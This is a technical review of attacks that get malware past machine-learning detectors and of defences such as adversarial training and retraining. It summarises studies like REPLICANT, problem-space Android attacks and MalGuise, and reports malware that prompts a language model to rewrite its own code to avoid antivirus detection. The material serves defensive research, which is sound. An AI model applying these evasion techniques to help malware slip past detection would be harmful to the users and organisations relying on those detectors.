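The detector scored 0.57, compared with about 0.02 for a random ranking. This score is not the share of malicious files it caught. The detector ranked a randomly chosen malicious file above a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time, but the test had 303,000 harmless files, so a threshold that flagged just 1% of them would raise 3,030 false alarms. Even if the detector caught all 6,315 malicious files at that threshold, about a third of its alarms would be wrong.

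The ordinary test was half malware, so the last two columns exaggerate the gap. But these files were also unusually hard for detectors in the fairer comparison with new families in an earlier section.

An out-of-date detector is probably not the main reason for the poor results on the undetected files. Joyce and colleagues collected these files over all 64 weeks, including the 52 that supplied the training data, so the detector had learned from other files of the same age as much of this malware. More frequent retraining might help less than it does with ordinary drift, unless the new training data include corrected labels for files like these.

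Scores for a single format depend partly on which detector is used. The Android detector scored only 0.24, but the detector trained on all formats scored 0.76 on the same 256 apps. The low Android score may therefore reflect a weakness in one model more than unusual skill at evasion among Android malware authors. On 64-bit Windows files, the specialised detector did better, scoring 0.47 against 0.32.

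Nobody knows how many of the 6,315 files their authors had first run through a checking service. Some may have escaped detection only because they were new or rare. The set also leaves out the malware that evaded detection most successfully, the files that no engine ever flagged. Because EMBER2024 has fixed weekly quotas, the set can't be used to estimate what share of new malware goes undetected.

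### Do criminals use laboratory methods?

Many laboratory attacks use gradients, which measure how much each small change to a file's features would raise or lower the detector's score. This lets the attacker choose the most useful changes directly. To calculate a gradient, the attacker needs access to the detector's internals or a substitute model that behaves similarly.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that criminals rarely use gradients to evade detectors because easier methods work. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no real incident that involved gradients. They then examined a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake web pages. In July 2022, there were some 9,000 phishing pages that the detector could not classify confidently,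 most of which simply looked different from its training data.

The group studied a smaller set of the remaining pages by hand. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which makes the same argument, reports that this set had 100 pages and lists some of the tricks, such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo. Apruzzese and colleagues note that attackers have known such techniques for decades.

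A 2021 contest suggests that people can evade a detector by guessing. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, but Apruzzese and colleagues argue that the attacker's time matters more. Only three of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at the leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 gave a cost in money.

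Real systems can also be harder for attackers to study than a single model. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, and the first ones are meant to block attacks that rely on many attempts. The filter doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which message triggered the response or whether machine learning was involved.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* acknowledges that it cannot prove the claim in its title. Its case studies cover phishing and spam, not malware. The phishing sample also contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it excluded any carefully optimised page that the detector confidently passed as harmless. And a finished file usually doesn't show whether its author used gradients or evaded the detector by luck.

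Later evidence hasn't settled the question. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had described as real-world. It argues that many pose little practical risk, for example because academics carried them out without criminal motive, or because the attack would not achieve a criminal's goal. In the neighbouring field of network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the lack of any confirmed case of an attacker using gradients.

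An attacker can run much the same search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the one that works best and repeats. Without gradients to show which parts of the file are worth changing, the attacker needs more attempts, but that matters less if a program makes them. The paper assumes such an attacker and doesn't report any cases of criminals doing this.

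Suppose one in 200 random changes gets malware past a detector, and each attempt is independent. The attacker will need 200 attempts on average. At the pace of the author on Anubis, who took about seven minutes per version, that is roughly 24 hours of continuous work. A script that tries one version a minute would take a little over three hours. (The one-in-200 rate is only an illustration.)

This reply fits the economic argument. If criminals choose the cheapest method that works, they should adopt automated search once it costs less than guessing by hand. Its cost depends mostly on how easily they can get the detector's verdicts. Automated search is of little use against a detector that gives no feedback or that blocks a user after a few dozen similar files, but it could be very useful against an antivirus product running on the attacker's own computer.

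### Language models

Language models could make automated rewriting even easier, because they can be prompted to change a program's code without changing what it does. Public reports already describe criminals and spies using language models, but mostly for purposes other than rewriting code.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in its *AI Threat Tracker* of November 2025 that Russian state hackers had used a program called PROMPTSTEAL against targets in Ukraine. The program used a language model to generate commands for collecting information and documents from an infected computer, but not to rewrite the malware to avoid detection.

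The other program, PROMPTFLUX, was closer to adaptive evasion. It prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus products would be less likely to recognise it. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development and saw no evidence that it could break into a victim's network. Code that looks different each time isn't necessarily harder to detect, especially for a system that monitors what the program does.

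The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks" (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Its statement covers hacking as a whole, so it doesn't show that more malware is getting past machine-learning detectors.

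Saul and colleagues expect malware campaigns to grow in scale and sophistication as attackers gain access to AI tools. Attacks observed so far support the prediction about scale better than the one about sophistication.

### Choosing an attacker to plan for

Most organisations can realistically expect, at minimum, an attacker who knows nothing about the detector's internals, tests against commercial antivirus products before release and can produce a new version within minutes. Weekly or monthly retraining will not outpace that attacker on any single file, but it can limit how long the same trick keeps working.

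Antivirus companies should assume that attackers can buy their products and test malware against them in private, limited mainly by time and computing power. Assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the model is useful for a worst-case test, but there is little public evidence that such attackers are typical.

The table separates what researchers or police have observed from what remains unknown. "Time to adapt" means the time between one version the attacker tries and the next.

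| Attacker | Knowledge of the detector | Queries available | Time to adapt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author using a public sandbox | Reports on the program's behaviour | Unknown; groups of similar uploads averaged 4.5 files | About 7 minutes in one case | Observed |
| Customer of a checking or repacking service | Verdicts from commercial engines | As many as the customer pays for | Unknown | Observed |
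| Skilled person guessing by hand | Responses to queries | 320 and 608 used by two contest teams | Unknown | Observed in a phishing contest |
| Attacker running an automated random search | Responses to queries | Unknown | Unknown | Modelled by researchers; criminal use unknown |
| Author of malware that rewrites itself with a language model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Prototype in 2025 |
| Attacker using gradients | The detector's internals or a substitute model | Unlimited on the attacker's own copy | Unknown | Laboratory; no confirmed criminal case |

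## Testing a detector against an attacker who adapts

An organisation that knows which attacker it is planning for can test its detector by simulating that attacker. The tester takes malware that the detector catches, changes it as the attacker might, and measures the share that the detector now classifies as goodware, called the evasion rate. This rate depends as much on what the tester lets the attacker know and do as on the detector, so it means little unless those rules are stated.

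### What the attacker knows

Tests usually give the attacker one of three levels of access:

- Full access. The attacker has the model itself and can calculate which change would lower its score the most. Researchers call this a white-box test.
- Scores only. The attacker submits a file and gets back a number such as 0.83. If a change brings the number down to 0.71, the attacker knows to keep it, although the detector still labels the file malware.
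- Verdicts only. The attacker learns just "malware" or "goodware". Most single changes leave the verdict as it was, so the attacker gets little guidance. This is the strictest kind of black-box test.

An attacker with limited access can first practise on a substitute model, where every score is visible, and then try to evade the real detector (the target). A report on a test in which the attacker sees only the target's verdicts should therefore describe the substitute too. If the substitute uses the same features and the same kind of model as the target, the attacker has much more information about the target than its verdicts alone provide.

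A test in which the attacker sees only the detector's verdicts most closely matches the position of a criminal checking service's customer. Giving the attacker full access is the safer choice for judging a defence, because a low evasion rate in a verdict-only test may just mean that the attacker searched badly. The difference in evasion rates can be small. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked ordinary Android detectors under both conditions. Over three years of malware, the evasion rate averaged 99.9% with full access and 93.9% with verdicts only.

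### Changing features and changing programs

The quickest way to test a detector is to edit the feature vector. For a detector like Drebin, the tester changes zeros to ones until the score drops below the threshold. But this produces only a vector, and an attacker needs an app that installs, runs and still works as malware. Feature extraction discards most of the app, so the tester can't simply reverse it to turn the edited vector into a new app. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call this the inverse feature-mapping problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*.

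Write φ(*z*) for the feature vector of an app *z*. A feature-level attack looks for a change δ such that the detector labels φ(*z*) + δ as goodware. A program-level attack has to find an edit *T* to the app itself, and the edit usually brings in features that the attacker didn't ask for:

φ(*T*(*z*)) = φ(*z*) + δ + η.

The extra term η stands for these side-effect features. Suppose the attacker wants to add one harmless web address. The code that contains the address may also call a system function and need a permission, so three features change from 0 to 1 instead of just one. The two extra features may make the malware harder or easier to detect.

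Feature-level tests can also make a detector look stronger than it is. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) rounded every altered vector back to valid values, such as zero or one for a permission. With one of its two attacks, this undid every change to the static features, and the attack never succeeded. The paper rightly doesn't count that failure as evidence of robustness.

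Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions for a realistic attack:

1. Available changes. The tester lists the edits that the attacker can make automatically. In Android tests these are often additions only, because removing a call or a permission could break the malware.
2. Preserved behaviour. The changed app must still do its harm. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so testers run both versions through the same checks and compare the results.
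3. Plausibility. An analyst who opens the app should find nothing obviously artificial. This is hard to automate and may take a human reviewer.
4. Survival of preprocessing. Simple clean-up steps before the model must not undo the change. One early attack added permissions to the manifest, and a tool that looks for unused permissions could remove them.

Pierazzi and colleagues then designed an attack to meet all four. They tested the attack on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, and it got malware past both Drebin and a hardened version of it. Making an evasive app took a few minutes on average.

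The attack transplants pieces of harmless apps into malware, and researchers dispute whether the modified apps still work. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) argue in *DroidBreaker* that transplants often produce apps that crash or fail to build. In one of their examples, transplanting a single web address also brought in an entire telephony class. Most earlier researchers checked only that a modified app could install and start. But malware often works in the background, so an app can open normally after its harmful part has stopped working.

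Scano and colleagues run the original and modified apps and compare their logs and system calls. They conclude that weaker checks have led researchers to overestimate evasion considerably. Even under this stricter test, their own attack, which makes smaller edits, had high evasion rates against four detectors and cut detections on VirusTotal roughly in half.

### An attack that learns from a substitute

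REPLICANT, from August 2026, is by its creators' count the largest study of malware evasion so far. Earlier Android attacks worked out a separate set of changes for each malware sample. REPLICANT instead trains a policy, a neural network that takes an app's current features and chooses whether to add another piece of harmless code or submit the app to the detector.

The policy learns by trial and error on a substitute detector. It gets a large reward when an app passes as goodware and a small penalty for every change and every failed submission, so it learns to keep both to a minimum. McFadden and colleagues then applied the policy to the target, which returned only verdicts. The policy could make up to twenty queries for each malware sample.

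They used an extended version of Chow and colleagues' Google Play dataset, with 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. The seven detectors were a linear support vector machine, a hardened version of it, a random forest, DeepDrebin, HCC, DRMD, and RAMDA, a neural network designed to resist evasion. Each used three feature sets in turn: Drebin's (10,000 features), APIGraph's (11,912) and RAMDA's (379).

The group split each training year's data in half and trained the substitute on one half and the target on the other, to keep the two separate. With two training years, this gave 1,764 pairings of substitute and target, and the group repeated everything ten times with different random seeds. The test malware came from the year after the target's training data and included only samples that all seven detectors caught, so that every attack used the same malware.

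The table compares the policy with finished samples, meaning apps that the same policy had already changed until they got past the substitute.

| Difference between substitute and target | Evasion rate, policy | Average queries | Evasion rate, finished samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training files only | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Training period | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Kind of model | 87.4% | 5.8 | 44.7% |
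| Feature set | 78.8% | 7.6 | 42.5% |
| Model, features and period | 73.0% | 8.5 | 41.3% |
| Average of all pairings | 78.8% | 7.4 | 43.3% |

An attacker doesn't seem to need a substitute model from the same year as the target. Using a different feature set from the target's hurts the attack much more, because some changes then have no effect on the target's features. This problem was worst with RAMDA's small feature set. A policy trained on it had learned only changes that affect a small part of the larger sets, and many changes learned on a larger set had no effect on RAMDA's features.

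DRMD was the hardest detector to evade. When the substitute differed from DRMD in every respect, the policy got 41.1% of malware past it, while finished samples got only 4.2% past. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to DRMD's unusual training, which also uses reinforcement learning and gives it a decision boundary unlike the other detectors'. But when the substitute was another DRMD model with the same features, the evasion rate was 90.2%. Much of DRMD's protection therefore depended on the attacker not having a similar model.

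The group also ran the same attack with every choice made at random, and it evaded detection 59.4% of the time. This is about three quarters of the learned policy's rate, so most of REPLICANT's success came from having enough harmless code to add and twenty chances to submit. The best earlier Android attack reached 65.2%, but the earlier attacks were at some disadvantage because two of the three normally use the target's scores and had to use the substitute's instead.

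### Why a policy transfers better than samples

A finished sample has just enough changes to get past the substitute. Suppose a detector flags any app with a score above 0, and a malicious app scores 3.0 on both the substitute and the target. Three additions lower its score on the substitute by 1.0, 0.9 and 1.2, to −0.1, so the attacker stops there. The same additions lower its score on the target by only 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, to 0.6, so the target still flags the app.

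The finished sample has failed, but the policy can continue. In this illustration, it makes a fourth addition that lowers the score by 0.7 to −0.1, and the app passes. The policy never sees the target's score. It uses what it learned from many apps about which additions tend to help, and makes more of them when a submission fails. This knowledge transfers to other detectors better than the exact position of one detector's boundary.

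The policy's advantage comes partly from having twenty submissions, while a finished sample has only one. The policy overtook finished samples after about three queries on average, so an attacker who expected to lose access after the first alarm might do better with finished samples.

### Older detectors are easier to evade

The substitute's training year made no difference, but the target's age did. McFadden and colleagues repeated the test with malware from the target's training year and from each of the next three years. The table also shows how much unmodified malware the detectors missed. The last column combines those misses with the policy's evasion rate to give a rough estimate.

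| Test malware | Missed with no attack | Evasion rate, random choices | Evasion rate, policy | Still caught after the attack, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training year | 35.6% | 46.2% | 70.0% | 193 |
| One year later | 63.8% | 58.9% | 78.7% | 77 |
| Two years later | 86.6% | 77.1% | 89.4% | 14 |
| Three years later | 95.0% | 87.6% | 95.4% | 2 |

(The estimate assumes that all detected malware is equally easy to disguise. The miss rates are for detectors trained on 2021 apps, while most of the evasion rates also include detectors trained on 2022 apps.)

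The 95.4% applies only to malware that the detectors still caught after three years, so it is less alarming than it looks. By then they were missing 950 of every 1,000 malicious apps without any attack, and the attack added about 48. Against malware from the training year, it added about 451. Evasion therefore adds the most misses when a detector is new, because the detector still catches more malware. Retraining can restore much of the detection lost to drift, but even a detector tested on malware from its own training year lost 70% of the samples under attack.

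The attacker's skill also matters less as the detector ages. The policy's lead over random choices shrank from 24 points to 8. This may be because newer malware already scores close to the threshold on an old detector, so adding almost any harmless code is enough to evade it.

Labelling also affects the result. When McFadden and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with a labelling threshold of four antivirus engines instead of two, the detectors missed less malware, but the average evasion rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. They attribute the rise to more malware qualifying for the test, because all the detectors caught it, and to cleaner labels producing better substitutes.

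*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* only partly agrees with REPLICANT. It tests seven kinds of model on KronoDroid apps from 2008 to 2020, a longer period than REPLICANT covers. As the gap between training and test years grew, accuracy on altered apps fell further below its level when training and test apps came from the same year. The rank correlation between the gap and this drop in accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, depending on the features and on whether the apps ran on real phones or emulators.

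That loss includes mistakes the models would have made on the unaltered apps. The paper's attack success rate excludes them by counting only verdicts that were right before the change and wrong afterwards. This rate rose for some models trained on the earliest years. But for models trained on one year of static features, the median success rate in later years was almost the same as in the training year (1.02 times as high on emulators and 1.00 times on real phones).

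This was a much weaker attack than REPLICANT. It made a single round of changes, to about five static features per app, and got no feedback from the target. Its success rate also included harmless apps that the detector labeled as malware after the changes. Both studies show that old detectors do worse under attack, but the evidence that evasion itself gets easier as a detector ages comes mainly from REPLICANT.

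### What laboratory attacks leave out

REPLICANT's results come from feature vectors. McFadden and colleagues calculated in advance how each piece of code would change an app's features and ruled out combinations that would conflict inside a real app. But the pieces come from the kind of transplant that Scano and colleagues found unreliable. The share of malware that would evade the detector and still work is therefore probably below 78.8%, though nobody has measured by how much.

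All the detectors in the study also use static features. Transplanted code of this kind normally never runs, so it should make little difference to a sandbox report. Evading a behavioural detector therefore requires a different attack. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) presents one for Windows that adds harmless calls to system functions so that the sequence of calls looks less suspicious.

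When Digregorio and colleagues edited recorded sequences, about 98% to 99% got past the detector, as long as the additions could make up at least half the original length. When they changed the programs themselves and ran them again, the success rate ranged from 57% to 99%, depending on the settings, and the highest figure came from only 73 runs. Changes that suit one recording can fail on the next because timing, network conditions and other running programs affect how malware behaves. The modified programs kept their original behaviour in 89% of cases. Digregorio and colleagues consider this a lower bound, since some of the differences may have been ordinary variation between runs.

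Because REPLICANT uses a fixed list of changes, its results could be too low or too high for a particular attacker. In a smaller test on Drebin's features, the policy evaded the same detectors 95.5% of the time with the full list and 76.6% with a list of 662 changes. A real malware author can also rewrite or encrypt code, which isn't on the list, while a less capable one may not be able to transplant code reliably. A detector hardened against one list can still be vulnerable to changes outside it.

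A failed submission in this test has no consequence except using up one of the twenty queries. This is realistic for an attacker who tests privately on a purchased copy of the product, but REPLICANT would probably do worse against a service that blocks or delays repeated submissions.

Commercial products do more than run a single model. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, ran five published attack tools on two collections of Windows malware. The 2018 EMBER model detected 18,750 of the original files in the first collection and 25,204 in the second. The tools produced versions that the model missed for 98.4% of those files in the first collection and 92.2% in the second.

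The tools were much less successful against the newer EMBER2024 model, and most of the ten leading antivirus products that Košťál and Jureček selected resisted the modified files well. Some other engines on VirusTotal were easy to evade, though engines there may run with different settings from the products that customers buy. Earlier results for individual tools vary widely. The developers of one reported evasion rates of 54% against EMBER and about 2% against commercial engines, while those of another reported 93% and 99% against two commercial products. A high evasion rate against the 2018 EMBER model is therefore weak evidence about a current product, but a product isn't safe just because it is commercial.

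The project also shows how easily faulty files can enter such a test. One tool sometimes returned a file unchanged or gave the same output for many different inputs. Košťál and Jureček removed these files but didn't check whether the remaining ones still worked.

### When no version can evade

Some malware may have no version that both works and gets past a given detector. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, makes this argument formally. Let *V*(*m*) be the set of all working variants of a malicious program *m*. The variants that evade a detector *D* are

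*E*(*m*, *D*) = {*m*′ in *V*(*m*) such that *D*(*m*′) = goodware}.

This set may be empty, because the detector may flag every working variant, in which case no attack can succeed. Even when the set isn't empty, no fixed number of attempts is enough to find an evasive variant for every combination of malware, detector and attack. A thousand failures therefore don't prove that a sample can't evade the detector, because the attack may have missed a variant that can.

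The argument shows that such samples are possible, but it doesn't identify any. It also holds for an unusable detector that flags every file. A claim that some malware can't evade detection is reassuring only if the detector also has an acceptable false-positive rate.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove a related condition that is more useful in practice. A program-level attack can succeed only if a feature-level attack can succeed within the same limits, because every working app has a feature vector. If a tester could show that no permitted feature vector evades the detector, that would also show that no permitted edit to the app can evade it.

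Rullo took five malware samples from each of 57 Windows families and used 11 methods to attack MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. Individual methods failed on between 3.5% and 99% of the samples, but only 1.7%, or about five of the 285, resisted all 11. Rullo didn't run the modified samples to check that they still worked, so the true number of resistant samples could be higher. Still, the spread between methods is a good reason to distrust a robustness claim based on a single attack.

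### What a report must state

- The attacker's knowledge. Say whether the attacker had the model, its scores or only its verdicts, and which features, model type and training data the substitute shared with the target.
- The queries. Give the limit, the average number used and what happened after an alarm. The evasion rate after one query is worth reporting too, since some attackers will get only one.
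- The allowed changes. List them, and show how well random choices from the same list do. Say how many of the modified programs the testers actually ran, and how they compared the behaviour with the original's.
- The false-positive rate. Measure it on recent goodware, at the threshold used in the attack. A tester can lower the evasion rate just by flagging more files. Košťál and Jureček chose a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 0.1%, but it came from figures for an earlier EMBER model and they didn't recheck it.
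- The sample dates. Give the dates of the training files and the test malware, along with the share of that malware the detector missed before any changes. In one of Košťál and Jureček's collections, EMBER missed 92.5% of the final modified files, but it had already missed 57.9% of the originals.

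## Making a detector harder to evade and keeping it so through updates

Developers can train a detector on the modified malware from an evasion test. This method, called adversarial training, is one of the few defences against evasion that have consistently worked in experiments, according to McFadden and colleagues. It makes known attacks much less successful, but the protection can disappear when attackers find new ways to modify malware, and it weakens when the operator updates the detector as usual.

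### The worst version of every file

Ordinary training looks for the model settings *θ* that give the smallest average error on the training files as they are. Adversarial training assumes that an attacker will first change each file in the most damaging way available. Its objective is

min over *θ* of E [ max over *x*′ in Δ(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x*′; *θ*), *y*) ].

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

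- *f*(*x*′; *θ*) is the detector's score for a modified file *x*′, and *y* is the file's true label.
- *L* is the loss, which is large when the score is confidently wrong.
- Δ(*x*) is the set of versions of file *x* that an attacker could make without breaking the malware.
- The maximum is the loss on the most damaging version in that set.
- E is the average of these worst cases over the training files.
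- The minimum means that training adjusts *θ* to make this average as small as possible.

Suppose a detector gives a malicious app a score of 0.9, where 1 means certain malware. Adding an advertising library lowers the score to 0.5, and adding map code instead lowers it to 0.1. With a standard loss, −ln(score), the three versions have losses of 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. Ordinary training uses the original app's loss of 0.11, while adversarial training uses the highest loss, 2.30. Once training has raised the score of the version with map code, the version with the advertising library may have the highest loss, so the search for the worst version has to be repeated.

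Developers cannot check every version of a malicious app that an attacker could make. REPLICANT's attack has 3,143 possible additions for Drebin's features, and there are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose ten of them. Developers therefore use an attack program to search for bad cases, and the hardened detector learns only from the cases that the program finds.

### Fifteen rounds of hardening

McFadden and colleagues hardened seven Android detectors that used Drebin's features over 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new REPLICANT policy with full access to the current detector. They added every modified app that evaded the detector during this training to the detector's training set, then retrained the detector. With a fixed amount of policy training per round, the number of new evasive apps fell sharply after five rounds, so they doubled the amount every five rounds.

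For comparison, they also hardened the detectors with the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which always adds the piece of harmless code that lowers the score most (the "greedy attack" in the table). They then ran both attacks with full access to the finished detectors, using malware from the two years after the training period. The table gives evasion rates for five of the detectors and the average for all seven.

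| Detector | Hardened with REPLICANT, attacked by REPLICANT | Hardened with REPLICANT, attacked by greedy attack | Hardened with greedy attack, attacked by REPLICANT | Hardened with greedy attack, attacked by greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| HCC | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
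| DRMD | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| **Average of all seven** | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on REPLICANT's samples cut average evasion to 9.9% for REPLICANT and 16.3% for an attack not used in the training. After training on the greedy attack, REPLICANT's evasion rate was still 62.4%. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, because the greedy attack keeps reusing the same small group of changes, while a REPLICANT policy tries many different sequences as it learns.

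Testing a detector only against the attack used to harden it can be misleading. The greedy attack evaded the random forest hardened against it only 7.8% of the time, but REPLICANT got 77.4% of the malware past the same model. Training on the more varied samples does not guarantee resistance to the greedy attack, which still evaded HCC about half the time after such training.

Hardening lowered the average F1 in the first test month from 0.804 to 0.748 with REPLICANT and to 0.773 with the greedy attack. The loss varied widely among detectors. F1 fell from 0.787 to 0.608 for SecSVM, a linear detector designed to resist evasion, but only from 0.833 to 0.818 for the random forest, and it did not fall for DeepDrebin. Since F1 reflects both missed malware and false alarms, an operator would still need to check how much of the loss came from each.

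Over three years without updates, the hardened detectors did slightly better than the originals on unmodified apps, with an average AUT of 0.295 against 0.267. Both scores are too low for practical use. McFadden and colleagues think training on the modified samples helped most of the detectors recognize later malware.

### When the attacker learns new changes

In the tests above, the attacker and the defender had the same list of changes. To test what happens when the attacker's list grows, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors again with only half of the full list. They then attacked the detectors six times, first with the same half and then with another tenth of the full list added each time.

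REPLICANT evaded detectors hardened on varied samples 8.7% of the time with the original half of its list and 91.3% of the time once the list had doubled. For detectors hardened with the greedy attack, the rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. The advantage of training on varied samples shrank from about 41 percentage points to about 5.

This is a serious weakness because both halves consisted of pieces of harmless code from the same collection, and detectors hardened on the whole collection had held evasion to 9.9%. Detectors hardened on only one half had apparently learned to disregard particular additions rather than harmless additions in general. McFadden and colleagues conclude that developers must keep repeating adversarial training as attackers gain new techniques.

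### Hardening and monthly updates

A hardened detector still becomes less effective over time, so its operator has to update it. McFadden and colleagues followed the detectors for three years under five update plans. The plans with active learning used 400 newly labelled apps a month. In the last plan, which they call robust active learning, they also ran one round of REPLICANT hardening on each month's malware and added the evasive samples to the update. The table gives averages over the three years.

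| Update plan | F1 on unmodified apps (AUT) | Evasion, full access | Evasion, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.267 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 0.498 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training, no updates | 0.295 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then ordinary active learning | 0.479 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 0.490 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled F1 but barely reduced evasion, while adversarial training greatly reduced evasion but barely improved F1. Ordinary updates to a hardened detector recovered most of the F1 gain, but evasion rose back to 19.4%. Mixing unmodified and modified samples in each update kept nearly all of the F1 gain and the reduction in evasion.

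McFadden and colleagues trained the attack policies in this table for the original training period and did not retrain them as the detectors changed. This probably makes a large difference to the evasion rate. Policies trained afresh against hardened detectors had an evasion rate of 9.9% in the earlier test, compared with 0.1% for the fixed policies here. The two tests covered different periods, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is hard to explain otherwise.

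The 0.6% is therefore good evidence that mixed updates preserve protection against an old attack. It doesn't show how the detector would do against an attacker who trains a new policy after every update. The test also didn't give the attacker new changes, which had undone most of the protection in the previous experiment.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, did test an attacker who adapts every month, though only against ordinary active learning. They used the same Google Play dataset and updated 12 published detectors with 400 labels a month. Each month they ran five attacks against the latest version. The strongest was the greedy attack with full access, which could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each app. Despite the updates, it got at least 95.7% of detected malware past every ordinary detector except RAMDA, where it managed 64.4%. (One of the 12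 is built so that additions can't lower its score, and nothing got past it.)

Some detectors became harder to evade when the attacked malware entered the pool for labelling. The attacker now modified every malicious app, and analysts labelled the apps on which the detector was least confident. Evasion fell from 100% to 26.0% for DRMD and to 55.4% for DeepDrebin, because the monthly labels included examples of the attack. It fell only to 82.9% for HCC and stayed at 100% for Drebin. The attack still lowered DRMD's F1 from 0.436 to 0.323.

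### A Windows detector that adapts to drift

The Android attacks all add code in much the same way. A defence can give quite different results when the attacks differ in kind. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) found this in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, where they studied AdvDA, the domain-adaptation method from the section on retraining. Their version turns each Windows program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. They trained it on malware from March to May 2024, updated it each month from July to November with 500 labelled files, and tested it on the following month.

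They used two attacks:

- The feature-level attack has full access to the model and changes the brightness of every pixel slightly, by at most 2 or 8 steps on a scale of 255.
- The program-level attack, MalGuise, edits the program itself. It redirects function calls through a new section that contains instructions with no effect, and uses the detector's score to decide which calls to redirect. It can enlarge the file by at most 5%.

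The feature-level attack evaded the undefended detector every time, and MalGuise evaded it 12.9% of the time. Li and colleagues then trained versions of the detector on samples from one attack or the other. The table gives averages over the five months and over false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

| Modified samples used in training | Evasion, pixel changes up to 2 | Evasion, pixel changes up to 8 | Evasion, MalGuise | Unmodified malware caught | Hours per update |
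|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Pixel changes up to 2, old and new files | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new malware only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new malware | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training on pixel changes gave no useful protection against MalGuise, and vice versa. Protection also didn't extend to larger changes of the same kind. A detector trained on changes of up to 2 steps let 75.9% through when the attacker used up to 8. Training with up to 8 steps reduced that to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unmodified malware.

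The last row shows the worst trade-off. Modifying the old malware as well added nearly 18 hours to each update and cut detection of unmodified malware by more than half, while the improvement was only 1.9 points, less than the variation between months. This version replaced the original malware with modified samples in training, whereas REPLICANT's hardening used both, which may be one reason detection of unmodified malware fell so much less there.

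The third row matters most in practice because MalGuise produces real programs. Reducing evasion from 12.9% to 5.1% with almost no loss in detection is useful, but the undefended detector was already unusually hard to evade. The same attack evaded MalConv, which reads raw bytes, over 90% of the time. The comparison covers only malware that all nine versions of the detector caught, which left between 54 and 541 files per test.

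Li and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, running two detectors, one hardened against each attack, and flagging a file if either one flags it. An attacker would have to evade both, but false alarms would also add up. Two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of goodware could together wrongly flag up to 2%.

### Training that anticipates the attacker's reply

In the min-max formula, the attacker wants exactly what the defender wants to avoid. Bilevel optimisation is more general, because it gives the attacker a separate goal, *L*ₐ:

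min over *θ* of E [ *L*(*f*(*x*\*; *θ*), *y*) ], where *x*\* is the version in Δ(*x*) that maximises *L*ₐ(*f*(*x*′; *θ*), *y*).

The attacker's goal could, for example, include the effort each change takes. The best version *x*\* depends on *θ*, so the defender has to choose settings that will still work after the attacker responds to them.

In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) approximate this by alternating attacks and retraining. The attack tool MAB-malware modifies the training malware until it evades the current detector. The defender adds the successful samples to those from all earlier rounds and retrains, and the tool then attacks the new detector. The process stops when the tool finds no new evasive samples. It closely resembles REPLICANT's 15 rounds, except that the number of rounds depends on the attacker's success.

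Using a random forest and three Windows malware families, they compared this with hardening a detector once. The table gives the evasion rate of a fresh attack on each finished detector.

| Family | Never hardened | Hardened once | Hardened over several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

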